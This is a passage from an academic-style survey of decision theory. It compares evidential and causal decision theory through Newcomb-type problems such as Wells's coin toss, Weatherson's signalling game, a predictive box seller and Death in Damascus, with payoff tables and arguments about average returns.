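Before she sees the light, EDT gives the opposite advice. The predictor arrives after the coin has landed, and its forecast has no connection with the toss, so buying is no evidence about the contents. She expects to lose $2,000 on average if she buys the box and to gain $1,000 if she takes it for free. The figures for 200 rounds of each choice show how the advice can change:

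| | Light on | Light off | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the box | 50 rounds, +$3,000 on average | 150 rounds, −$3,667 on average | −$2,000 on average |
| Takes it for free | 150 rounds, +$2,667 on average | 50 rounds, −$4,000 on average | +$1,000 on average |

This is the same kind of reversal as in Newcomb's problem and the baseball bets. Buyers do better than non-buyers both when the light is on and when it is off, but they do $3,000 worse overall because most buyers see it off. The light is connected with both the coin and the forecast, so seeing it makes the agent's choice evidence about the coin, which it wasn't before.

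The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Wells repeats the calculation for 99% accuracy and finds that buying is still ahead by about $200 whether the light is on or off. It does have to be very good, however. For accuracy R about each choice, the same method gives buying an advantage of

10,000(2R − 1)/(3 + 4R − 4R²) − 3,000 dollars,

which is positive only if R is above about 96.8%. At 90%, EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take the box for free. Newcomb's problem divides the theories at any accuracy above 50.05%. The demanding threshold in Wells's example comes from the price of the box, though, and if the price were $2,000, about 85% would be enough.

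### Who ends up poorer

A reflective follower of EDT can foresee all this at the first stage. If she looks at the light, she will buy the box and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free, because without seeing the light she has no reason to buy it. She then gains $1,000 on average but has paid $2,000, for an average loss of $1,000. She therefore pays the fee, and would have paid up to $3,000.

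| | First choice | Second choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT | Looks | Takes it for free | +$1,000 |
| Reflective follower of EDT | Pays $2,000 | Takes it for free | −$1,000 |
| Follower of EDT who doesn't foresee her second choice | Looks | Buys the box | −$2,000 |

Wells compares the first two. Both take the box for free, and for each of them a fair coin toss determined its contents before the predictor made any forecast. The only difference between them is the fee. He argues that the best explanation for this gap is that CDT gives rational advice in Newcomb Coin Toss and EDT doesn't, and he says "goodbye to evidential decision theory".

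The example avoids the problem with Arntzenius's baseball bets, where a causal theorist with foresight couldn't count on backing the Yankees after a bad announcement. In this example, she can count on taking the box for free because doing so is better by $3,000 in every state.

Wells also explains why Newcomb Coin Toss is consistent with Lewis's proof that no predictor can openly reward the choice that EDT counts as irrational. The case doesn't reward any particular choice in advance. The evidentialist loses money because she pays to avoid a choice that she will later regard as right.

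Bales's deadlock arose because the two camps disagree about whether a choice makes a difference to the contents of the opaque box. They have less to disagree about at the first stage of Wells's problem, because the agent's choices don't affect the coin and, before she has seen the light, aren't evidence about it either. On both the causal and the evidential view, then, comparing the two groups at that stage is fair as far as the contents are concerned. The comparison therefore supports a stronger argument than Newcomb's problem does, and an evidentialist who wants to call it unfair has to find some other difference between the groups.

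### Binding oneself in advance

She may say that she loses money only because she can't commit in advance. If she could settle both choices at the start, she would decide to look at the light, or at least not to pay, and then take the box for free. That plan has the highest evidential expected value, and it would earn her the same $1,000 that the follower of CDT gets.

Wells accepts this and distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the binding version, the agent writes both decisions on a card, gives it to a proxy, and watches from a soundproof glass cell while the proxy carries them out. The theories do equally well in this version. In the non-binding version, she has to make the second choice herself and has strong evidence that she will do whatever she then thinks rational. Following the philosopher John Pollock, Wells counts an act as an option only if the agent is certain she will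 do it if she tries. By that standard, the evidentialist doesn't have the option of looking and then taking the box for free. Wells thinks one sound argument against EDT is enough, so it doesn't matter that the binding version doesn't provide another.

The evidentialist can reply that the example only shows how useful being able to bind oneself is. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended a position of this kind in 2004. In the form Wells considers, a decision theory's odd consequences don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

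Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves in the non-binding version either, so that inability is a poor explanation of why one group ends up poorer. The principle also seems arbitrary to him. Being able to bind oneself adds an option, which makes it a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice in one problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in another.

The first answer needs a small qualification, because a shared inability can explain a difference if only one group needs the ability. Two people without umbrellas, for example, can differ in how wet they get if only one goes out in the rain. But the evidentialist needs to bind herself because of what she will choose under EDT after she sees the light, so a full explanation of the difference includes her theory.

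Wells does accept a weaker principle, which he takes from Christopher Meacham. If every decision theory has the same odd consequence when agents can't bind themselves, the consequence doesn't count against any of them. The principle doesn't help EDT in Newcomb Coin Toss, because CDT agents avoid the loss without binding themselves.

He adds that an evidentialist who could ensure that she follows CDT in this problem would want to do so, by EDT's own standard. Causal theorists also think it pays to become a one-boxer before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but there the change would cause the predictor to put in the million. In Wells's problem, the evidentialist wants to change her theory after the coin has landed and the predictor has finished. She doesn't expect to lose information, become irrational or change her values, so it is hard to see why she should distrust her later choice unless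 the rule behind it is flawed.

CDT runs into a similar problem with sequences of choices in Newcomb Insurance, a case from Ahmed's 2014 book that Schwarz (2021) discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if a nearly perfect predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

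| Plan | If the forecast was one box | If the forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Once an agent has settled on one box or both, she should bet at the second stage that the forecast was right. If she anticipates that bet, CDT may let her choose either one box or both, depending on what she thinks the predictor expected. But whichever plan she carries out, another would have paid more whatever the forecast was. The first row pays $50 less than the fourth in both columns, and the third pays $50 less than the second. Ahmed argues that if causal theorists reject one-boxing because an alternative does better in every state, they should reject these plans for the same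 reason.

Schwarz, who defends CDT, answers that an agent controls only the choice in front of her and should treat her future acts like someone else's. Nobody is irrational for failing to make a combination of choices that she couldn't make. The answer is reasonable, but an evidentialist in Wells's problem can give it too. At the first stage she can't make her later self take the box for free after seeing the light, and given what she will do later, paying the fee saves her $1,000 on average. A causal theorist who accepts Schwarz's answer therefore can't fault her first choice and has to explain what was wrong with the second.

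Newcomb Insurance doesn't reverse Wells's result about wealth, however. With a nearly perfect predictor, taking one box and betting that the forecast was right averages about $125, more than any other plan in the table. EDT recommends that plan, and so does the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers. People following a version of CDT that let them settle on taking both boxes would average only about $25, but the predictor would have left their opaque boxes empty, so they could still argue that they didn't have equal opportunities.

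### Ahmed's reply

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which followers of EDT have the same opportunities as followers of CDT but end up poorer. He holds that the example can yield four decision problems and that followers of EDT do at least as well in each, although he grants that they typically have better opportunities for money. He also describes a different case in which followers of CDT end up worse off than followers of EDT despite having the same opportunities. If that case works, the comparison Wells recommends doesn't favour CDT in every case either.

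Wells's choices lend some support to the claim about separate problems, because the evidentialist does at least as well on average in each choice taken separately. Among people who have seen the light on, buyers average $3,000 and people who take the box for free average $2,667. Among people who have seen it off, the averages are −$3,667 and −$4,000 respectively. Everyone who has paid not to see the light takes the box for free, whichever theory they follow, so they do equally well.

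She does have better opportunities in the two comparisons she wins. With a perfect predictor and the light on, every buyer's box contains the check, compared with two-thirds of the boxes that people take for free. With the light off, a third of the buyers' boxes contain it and none of the free ones do. A causal theorist can point out that any buyer would have been $3,000 better off taking her own box for free. So within each state of the light, the dispute is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and neither side should expect these figures to persuade the other.

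Wells's evidentialist falls behind at the first stage. Weatherson reports Ahmed's objection that comparing a follower of EDT with a follower of CDT there isn't like for like. Each knows which theory she will use when she comes to the box, so they have different evidence about something that matters to their present choice. A follower of CDT who expected to become a follower of EDT before the second stage would also pay the fee.

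If Ahmed is right, the theories agree about the fee whenever agents have the same beliefs about what they will do next. But comparing only such agents also makes it hard to count losses over several stages against a theory. An agent knows she will buy the box because she knows she follows EDT. Ahmed's standard treats this knowledge as part of her circumstances, while Wells wants to count it as a result of her theory.

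Weatherson objects that Ahmed's standard would exclude Newcomb's problem too. One-boxers and two-boxers who know their own theories also have different beliefs about what they face, so the average-return argument would fail in the problem its supporters devised it for. Weatherson concludes that Ahmed's complaint doesn't rescue the argument for EDT. He reads Wells as accepting arguments of this type only in order to refute them, although Wells calls his new argument sound.

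Ahmed could try to admit Newcomb's problem but exclude Wells's by requiring only that agents agree on the probabilities given each choice, as one-boxers and two-boxers do. In Newcomb Coin Toss, the two agents do not agree about what to expect given each first choice. The follower of EDT expects to lose $2,000 on average if she looks at the light, while the follower of CDT expects to gain $1,000 on average if she looks.

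This would give Ahmed the distinction he needs, but it again relies on the probabilities EDT uses. Two agents who share those probabilities and want the same things will agree on the evidential expected value of every option, so the agent who follows EDT's advice will always have the higher expected return. No problem that met the standard could show EDT doing foreseeably worse at a single choice, so EDT's success in such comparisons can't count as evidence for it.

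## A signalling game in which an irrelevant payoff decides the ranking

In Wells's example the agent chooses twice, and Ahmed could object that followers of EDT and CDT make the first choice with different expectations about what they will do at the second. Weatherson designed a game in which each player chooses only once per round, so nobody pays to restrain a later self. Followers of EDT still average about a third as much as followers of one version of CDT.

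### The rules

In a signalling game, one player knows some fact and another tries to infer it from what she does. Lewis introduced such games in a 1969 book on convention. Weatherson's version, Coins and Signals, is largely adversarial. Its players are Chooser, who is human, and Demon, who is an extremely good predictor. A round has four steps:

1. Demon predicts Chooser's policy, meaning what she will do if a coin lands heads and what she will do if it lands tails.
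2. A fair coin lands, and only Chooser sees the result.
3. Chooser publicly chooses Up or Down.
4. Demon guesses how the coin landed.

Demon gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin | Choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

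Demon bases its guess on both its prediction and the choice it has just seen. For example, if it expected Chooser to play Up on heads and Down on tails, it guesses heads when it sees Up. If it expected her to do the same thing either way, her choice gives it no information, so it tosses a coin of its own. It also tosses a coin if she makes a choice it didn't expect, such as Down when it expected Up in both cases.

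Chooser's choice can therefore affect Demon's guess, but not its earlier prediction. Weatherson assumes that the prediction is always right to keep the arithmetic simple. Readers who worry, as he does, that a prediction certain to be right would come too close to letting the choice affect the past can assume a very small chance of error instead.

### What followers of the two theories earn

If the coin lands heads, Up yields at least 40 and Down yields nothing, so every plausible theory recommends Up and Demon will have expected Chooser to choose it. If it lands tails, Chooser's payoff depends on what Demon expected her to do in that case.

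If Demon expected Up on tails too, it will toss its coin whatever she does. Up is then worth (40 + 28)/2, or 34, and Down is worth (0 + 44)/2, or 22. If Demon expected Down on tails, it will guess heads on seeing Up and tails on seeing Down. Up is then worth 40, because Demon guesses wrongly, and Down is worth 44, because Demon guesses correctly.

| On tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
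|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Whichever option Chooser picks, Demon almost certainly predicted it. So on tails, under EDT, she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and plays Down. On heads she plays Up. Her choice always reveals how the coin landed, and she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

On tails, Gallow's rule recommends Up because Up would improve more on its alternative than Down would. Someone who plays Up gets 34 and would have got 22 from Down, an improvement of 12. Someone who plays Down gets 44 and would have got 40 from Up, an improvement of 4. A follower of this rule therefore plays Up however the coin lands, so Demon has to guess at random. The four payoffs for Up are equally likely, so she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4, or 127.

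The follower of EDT does 10 better on tails but 180 worse on heads, even though both players do the same thing on heads. She gets 40 there, while the follower of Gallow's rule averages 220. Demon foresees that she would play Down on tails, so when she plays Up it knows that the coin has landed heads, and she never gets the 400.

### Choosing a policy before the toss

Chooser has four possible policies. If Demon predicts each of them correctly, they do as follows:

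| Policy | Average on heads | Average on tails | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 220 | 34 | 127 |
| Up on heads only | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Up on tails only | 0 | 28 | 14 |
| Always Down | 0 | 22 | 11 |

Suppose a follower of EDT could commit to one of these policies before the toss, and Demon could foresee which one she would pick. She would pick always Up, the policy with the highest evidential expected value. It gives her 10 less on tails but 180 more on heads.

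In the actual game she chooses after seeing the coin. Once it has landed tails, she can no longer get any of the payoffs for heads, so she considers only the 34 and the 44. She then prefers Down, although before seeing the coin she would have wanted to rule it out. She loses because she chooses after seeing the coin. If she had to choose without seeing it, she would play Up, so she would pay up to 85 to avoid seeing it, provided that Demon could foresee this as well. The evidentialist is similarly willing to pay for ignorance in Viewcomb.

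Some theories tell an agent to keep to the policy she would have chosen earlier. One that Isaacs and Levinstein describe, Christopher Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory, says roughly that an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone made predictions about her. Someone who follows it will one-box in Newcomb's problem and should always play Up in Coins and Signals, so she gets the higher average in both. But she has to play Up even after seeing tails, when she expects 34 from Up and could expect 44 from Down.

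### Four kinds of causal theory

Gallow's rule is one version of CDT, and other versions give different advice on tails. In 1981 Lewis thought the existing versions differed only in emphasis and formulation. Weatherson doubts this was true then and thinks it is certainly false now. He treats CDT as a family of theories and EDT as a single theory.

To compare them, he uses a general table for two options and a nearly perfect predictor:

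| | Predicted Up | Predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | a | b |
| Down | c | d |

EDT goes by whichever of a and d is larger. Weatherson counts a theory as causal if it recommends Up whenever a is greater than c and b is greater than d, as long as the choice doesn't affect the prediction. This is enough to settle Newcomb's problem. It doesn't settle what to do on tails in his game, where a is greater than c but d is greater than b, so that each option is the better one if Demon expected it. Causal theorists have given four different answers for cases of this kind:

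- Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson compare a with d, as EDT does. Their followers play Down on tails and average 42.
- Ralph Wedgwood, Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David James Barnett compare a + b with c + d. Here the totals are 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so their followers play Up and average 127.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco hold that either option is permissible. Their followers average 127 if they play Up on tails and 42 if they play Down.
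- James Joyce makes the answer depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option when she starts to deliberate.

Under the causal formula, her starting point can matter. If q is her probability that Demon expected Up on tails, Up is worth 40 − 6q and Down is worth 44 − 22q, so Up is better when q is above one quarter and Down is better when it is below. Leaning towards Up therefore gives an agent a reason to play Up, and leaning strongly enough towards Down gives her a reason to play Down. In the envelope game, by contrast, leaning towards either envelope made the other look better.

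The gap between 42 and 127 therefore separates EDT from only some versions of CDT. Followers of Arntzenius's version take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as followers of Gallow's do, but in Coins and Signals they earn no more than followers of EDT. If the averages show that EDT is mistaken, they also show that Arntzenius's version of CDT is mistaken. In Wells's case, by contrast, EDT does worse than every version of CDT.

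### Changing the 400

Weatherson next replaces the payoff of 400 with a variable, x, which Chooser gets if the coin lands heads, she plays Up and Demon guesses tails. A follower of Gallow's rule receives x in a quarter of her rounds, so her average is

(40 + x + 40 + 28)/4 = (108 + x)/4.

A follower of EDT never receives x, because Demon always guesses correctly when the coin lands heads, so her average is 42 whatever x is. The two averages are equal when x is 60.

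| x | Follower of Gallow's rule | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 42 |
| 60 | 42 | 42 |
| 100 | 52 | 42 |
| 400 | 127 | 42 |

Neither player changes her behaviour anywhere in this table. On heads, Up is certain to do better than Down as long as x is more than 0. On tails, the only case where the two theories disagree, neither player can get x, so its value gives her no reason to prefer either option. Raising x from 59 to 61 reverses the theories' ranking by average return without changing anything that is relevant, under either theory, to their disagreement.

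The payoff does matter to a follower of EDT who chooses a whole policy before the toss. When x is above 60, and not otherwise, Always Up has both a higher expected value for her and a higher average return than Up on heads only. So in this game, ranking theories by average return amounts to asking an evidentialist, before she sees the coin, which policy she would like to have. Once she sees tails, she may act against her answer.

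Gallow's rule ignores x even if Chooser applies it in advance to just those two policies. Both involve playing Up on heads, so for any given prediction their payoffs differ only on tails. She would pick always Up even when x is 20, though she could expect to average 32 with that policy and 42 with the other.

### What Weatherson concludes

Weatherson is criticising the average-return argument, and he says he isn't arguing against EDT. The argument favours EDT over Gallow's theory in Newcomb's problem and Gallow's theory over EDT in Coins and Signals. An evidentialist who thinks the first result refutes Gallow's theory should think the second refutes her own. Weatherson concludes that she cannot coherently rely on the argument.

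He also doesn't think the second result is a reason to adopt Gallow's theory, whose followers are still poorer in Newcomb's problem. He thinks a higher average in one problem means little if the ranking is reversed in another.

He draws a deeper lesson from the variable x. Both theories are consequentialist in a sense he takes from the economist Peter Hammond, which in this game means that an agent who has seen tails considers only what can still happen after tails. An average over whole rounds also includes what happens after heads, so it measures which theory would have been best for her to adopt at the start. If a follower of EDT ignores the payoffs for heads when choosing, she has no good reason to let them decide whether her choice was rational.

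An evidentialist could answer that a theory may be judged by things its followers ignore when they choose. For instance, an investor might follow a simple rule and judge it by its results over many years. But the investor would presumably change the rule if it kept doing badly. The evidentialist in Coins and Signals doesn't want to change hers, because on seeing tails she still thinks Down is the rational choice. If the average return over whole rounds were her standard of rationality, she would have to play Up.

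Weatherson has not proved that every consequentialist theory faces a case like this, although he thinks his example makes it more likely. He also leaves open whether people who reject consequentialism in Hammond's sense can use average-return arguments. He has in mind Levinstein and Nate Soares, who defended functional decision theory in 2020. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain it, followers of that theory ask what would happen if their decision procedure produced a different choice, including how a predictor's forecast would differ. It is therefore natural for them to consider how a way of choosing does as a whole. Weatherson believes there are separate arguments against such theories, especially from cases in which a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake, but he does not develop them.

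### Comparing players who know the same things

An evidentialist may reply, as Ahmed and Price did about the baseball bets, that we should compare only players with the same information. That reply was enough to defend EDT's advice on each of Mary's bets.

Sorting players by what they have seen does not remove the loss in Coins and Signals:

| | Saw heads | Saw tails |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | Plays Up, gets 40 | Plays Down, gets 44 |
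| Follower of Gallow's rule | Plays Up, averages 220 | Plays Up, averages 34 |

The follower of EDT is ahead by 10 among players who saw tails and behind by 180 among players who saw heads. To avoid the unfavourable comparison, she has to say that two players who both saw heads may still have different information.

They do differ in what they expect Demon to guess, because each knows which theory she follows, and so knows what she would have done on tails and what Demon expected. The follower of EDT is confident that Demon will respond to Up by guessing heads, while the follower of Gallow's rule thinks Demon is equally likely to guess heads or tails. By the standard Erica uses in Gallow's dialogue, they are not making the same choice, so the 180 doesn't count. The only comparison left is on tails, where EDT does better.

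Weatherson argues that this kind of complaint, which Ahmed made about Wells's case, doesn't apply here. All players would play Up on heads, and everyone knows it. On tails, he says, they have the same subjective states whichever theory they follow, so differences in belief can't explain why one plays Down and another plays Up. He is right about the choice, but a player who knows her own theory also has a view about what Demon expected her to do on tails, and the two players' views differ. They still share the probabilities given each option, and EDT and Gallow's rule use only those.

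But the follower of EDT loses only on heads, where even the probabilities given each option are different, so an evidentialist can still make Ahmed's complaint about that part of the comparison. Weatherson's best answer is that the beliefs differ on heads only because the theories recommend different choices on tails. If the evidentialist treats the difference as part of each player's circumstances, she excuses her theory from a loss that it helps to explain, as Ahmed did in Wells's case.

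She also has a reply that doesn't depend on how one sorts players by their beliefs. Demon's prediction about her was already in place before the coin landed, and she may ask how well she could have done against it. The averages for the two policies that matter are:

| | Demon expected always Up | Demon expected Up on heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 127 | 40 |
| Up on heads only | 121 | 42 |

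Always playing Up would have averaged 40 against the prediction Demon made about her, which is 2 less than she got. The other two policies would have done even worse. She can say that she did as well as she could in her situation, and that followers of Gallow's rule are richer because they faced a more favourable prediction.

This is the opportunity defence, which Ahmed rejects. If an evidentialist accepts it here, she can't dismiss it when a two-boxer says her opaque box was already empty. Wells, who requires equal circumstances for a fair comparison, would have to accept it in both cases. By his standard, Coins and Signals is no more a fair test of EDT than Newcomb's problem is of CDT.

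## Problems in which causal choosers lose although they could decline

A two-boxer can say that he was offered less, and that taking one box would have left him poorer still. He couldn't say this if another option would have paid him more in the same circumstances. Taking envelope X in Gallow's dialogue was already such a choice. Critics of CDT have constructed other cases, and in the simplest one the agent would have done better by keeping his money.

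### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller with two closed boxes. A buyer may purchase one of them for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer has no way of choosing at random that she couldn't foresee. His gains and losses are:

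| | She expected box 1 | She expected box 2 | She expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buys box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities for the three predictions. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability one half or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and it costs $1. CDT therefore recommends buying.

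Of 100 people who buy a box, the seller correctly predicts the choices of 75, who lose $1 each, and the other 25 gain $2 each. Together, the 100 buyers lose $25, an average of 25 cents each. EDT uses the 25% probability that a box is full given that the buyer chooses it, so it recommends buying neither.

People who declined were offered more, because the seller filled both boxes when she foresaw that they would decline, but only one for most of the buyers. This doesn't excuse the buyers, who could have kept their dollar. If they had declined all 100 purchases, with the contents of the boxes unchanged, they would have ended up 25 cents better off on average. In Newcomb's problem, holding the contents fixed in this way favours the two-boxer.

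A causal theorist can add that the other box would have paid the buyers even more, at least $1.25 on average. That is true, but a buyer who settles on the other box should then expect that one to be empty. Gallow's measure of waste doesn't help him either. If the seller is also 75% accurate about people who decline, and her errors are evenly split, those people miss out on more than $1.60 by not buying. Buyers miss out on only 25 cents by not declining, so the measure favours buying.

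The seller doesn't need to be a good predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes. At 55% accuracy, for example, she can use $2.10. A causal chooser then values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but buyers lose about 5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. As of October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

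### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she won't offer them if he pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday.

Under CDT, he treats his future choice on Monday like any other fact about the world. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss in this way.

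The Monday payment resembles the fee that Wells's evidentialist pays to avoid seeing the light. Seeing the light, however, would change her evidence between her two choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that the buyer learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday, and that the prediction is already in place on both days. The payment seems to come only from CDT treating a present choice differently from a future one.

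Spencer and Wells's Frustrater has the same structure but lets the agent keep a larger sum. An envelope contains $40, and boxes A and B contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box, it put the $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal expected values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is always worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. If the predictor is close to perfect, people who take a box get almost nothing on average.

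In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer adds a choice between two rooms. The first room pays $35, and the second contains the Frustrater's boxes and envelope. A causal chooser expects that she would take an empty box in the second room, so she takes the $35, although she knows the envelope contains $40. Spencer thinks a rational agent would never do this, because she would trust herself to take the envelope.

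### Death and the coin

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a story about Death into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, since Aleppo is the city listed for him in Death's appointment book. Death draws up the book weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if he is in the city listed.

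Suppose the man values his life at $1,000, and let q be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 1,000q dollars and staying in Damascus is worth 1,000(1 − q). If he leans towards Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better, and the reverse happens if he leans towards Damascus. This is awkward for CDT, but it doesn't make its followers do worse than anyone else, since everybody dies if Death is never wrong.

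Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a coin to the Death in Damascus problem. In the version that *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses, the man can pay $1 for a coin that decides which city he goes to. Death can foresee whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. Survival is worth $1,000 to him and the coin gives him a half chance of it, so buying the coin is worth $499 wherever Death is. Under CDT, the values of going to each city add up to $1,000, so at least one city is always worth $500 or more. He therefore refuses the coin, and people who refuse it always die.

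The arithmetic is the same in all three problems:

| | Causal value of the better risky option | Value of the safe option | Average for people who take a risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's boxes, 75% accuracy | At least $0.50 | $0 | −$0.25 |
| Frustrater, nearly perfect | At least $50 | $40 | About $0 |
| Death's coin, perfect unless the man buys it | At least $500 | $499 | $0 |

Someone who buys the coin can still die, but the coin's value doesn't depend on what Death predicted. Half the people who refused it would have lived if they had used it, even with Death in the same place.

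### Losses that declining would not have prevented

Professor Causey, who keeps touching electrical outlets in Elga's play, expects his repeated losses, but unlike the person who buys a box, he wouldn't have avoided them by declining. Suppose the outlets correctly predict 100 touches, and he loses 10 units from the shock each time, for a total of 1,000. If he hadn't touched the outlets in those same encounters, he would have received slightly worse shocks and lost 11 units each time, for a total of 1,100.

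Causey had also been touching the outlets one floor up, but he stopped when he learned they were ordinary. With the figures above, even a causal theorist should leave an outlet alone if she thinks the chance that it is ordinary is more than one in eleven, so a slight suspicion could explain some of the intuition against him. Buyers of the seller's boxes lose 25 cents on average even when everything is as described, although a reader might also suspect that the boxes are all empty.

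Death on Olympus, also from Soares and Levinstein, is the same kind of case as Causey's outlets. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or climb Mount Olympus, and Death goes where he predicts she will be. In either city she gets $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and nothing if he is there. Climbing is worth −$1 if Death is elsewhere and $500 if he is on Olympus, because she then gets to talk with the gods. Climbers average $500 and everyone else gets nothing. But someone who met Death in Aleppo would have lost $1 by climbing, so she can use the opportunity defence.

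This is true whenever one option dominates another, since the dominant option wins every replay. But in the seller's case, neither box dominates declining, because the buyer loses a dollar on either box if the seller expected him to buy it.

### Choices that shift during deliberation

The calculation in favor of buying used the beliefs the buyer had before he started deliberating. Like Joyce, Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks the buyer should use his later beliefs, which reflect what he has learned from deliberating.

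Soares and Levinstein work through a version of Death in Damascus without the coin, in which travel costs $1. An agent who is 90% sure that she will stay assigns a value of $100 to staying and $899 to fleeing. She therefore becomes more confident that she will flee, which is evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, and she evaluates the cities again. She can stop when her probability of staying is 50.05%, because the cities then look equally good. Joyce lets her pick either city at that point, while Harper thinks she should choose at random with those probabilities. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that the idea of ending in a mixed decision often depends on a miscalculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

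Adding the coin doesn't change where her deliberation ends. With free travel, each city is then worth $500 and the coin $499, so she still refuses it. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* points out that whether this costs her anything depends on whether Death can foresee how she breaks the tie. With life worth $1,000 and a $1 fee, his four cases are:

| What Death can foresee | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
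|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | $500 | $499 |
| The coin, but not the tie-break | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break, but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does worse in only one of the four. But an evidentialist can object to the first two rows. If an agent can leave the choice to a free process that Death can't foresee, doing so is one of her options, and EDT would recommend it.

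Ahmed's own case is in the third row. The post denies that CDT recommends staying undecided in this case, because an undecided agent knows she will die, so any definite choice looks better to her. But no definite choice is stable either. For example, if she is sure she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as likely to save her and is free. The post makes this more vivid by supposing that she must give up both arms for the coin. It leaves open whether decision theory should then make no recommendation or use a further rule, and notes that one such rule would rank deciding to use the coin best.

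Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, gives the same kind of answer to the problem with the seller. If the buyer is sure he will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he is sure he will decline, both boxes look full, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the box the buyer takes is full half the time and he gains 50 cents on average, while an evidentialist who declines gets nothing. The buyer then has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday.

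This reply works against a seller who can only guess what the buyer will do, but the seller in the example is right three times out of four. Schwarz accepts that the problem has no stable solution if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying is then right, and suggests either that declining is intuitively better or that no option is permitted or forbidden. On the second view, CDT recommends neither making a losing purchase nor keeping the dollar.

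Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, doubts that Death could foresee the tie-break, because past behaviour is a poor guide to such an extraordinary situation and a simulation of the agent's reasoning would stop at the tie. But something in the agent breaks the tie, and a simulation could include it even if the result feels random to her. The objection is even weaker against the seller, who only needs to predict somewhat better than chance.

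### Adding options or weighing them differently

If the agent could toss a coin of her own, she wouldn't need to buy one. Lu says she might as well flip the penny she would have paid with. This would solve the problem with Death if he couldn't foresee her toss, but Armendt warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it.

Choosing at random would help the buyer too, but the seller can adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that she watches him and empties the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing one would then cause him to lose, so he has a causal reason not to, which leaves him with the original options. They also note that CDT never requires a coin toss in the original offer. At most, he is indifferent between tossing a coin and not tossing one, and he may break the tie by alphabetical order.

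Another proposal is to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. Viewed from Monday, refusing both offers costs nothing, while paying to avoid the boxes costs 20 cents whatever the seller predicted. A buyer who keeps to the policy he would have chosen on Monday therefore avoids the certain loss. But in the simple offer he makes only one choice, so he still loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what happens if his wife, who shares his bank account and beliefs, makes the Monday decision. It isn't clear whether his choice on Tuesday should then follow a policy she would have liked.

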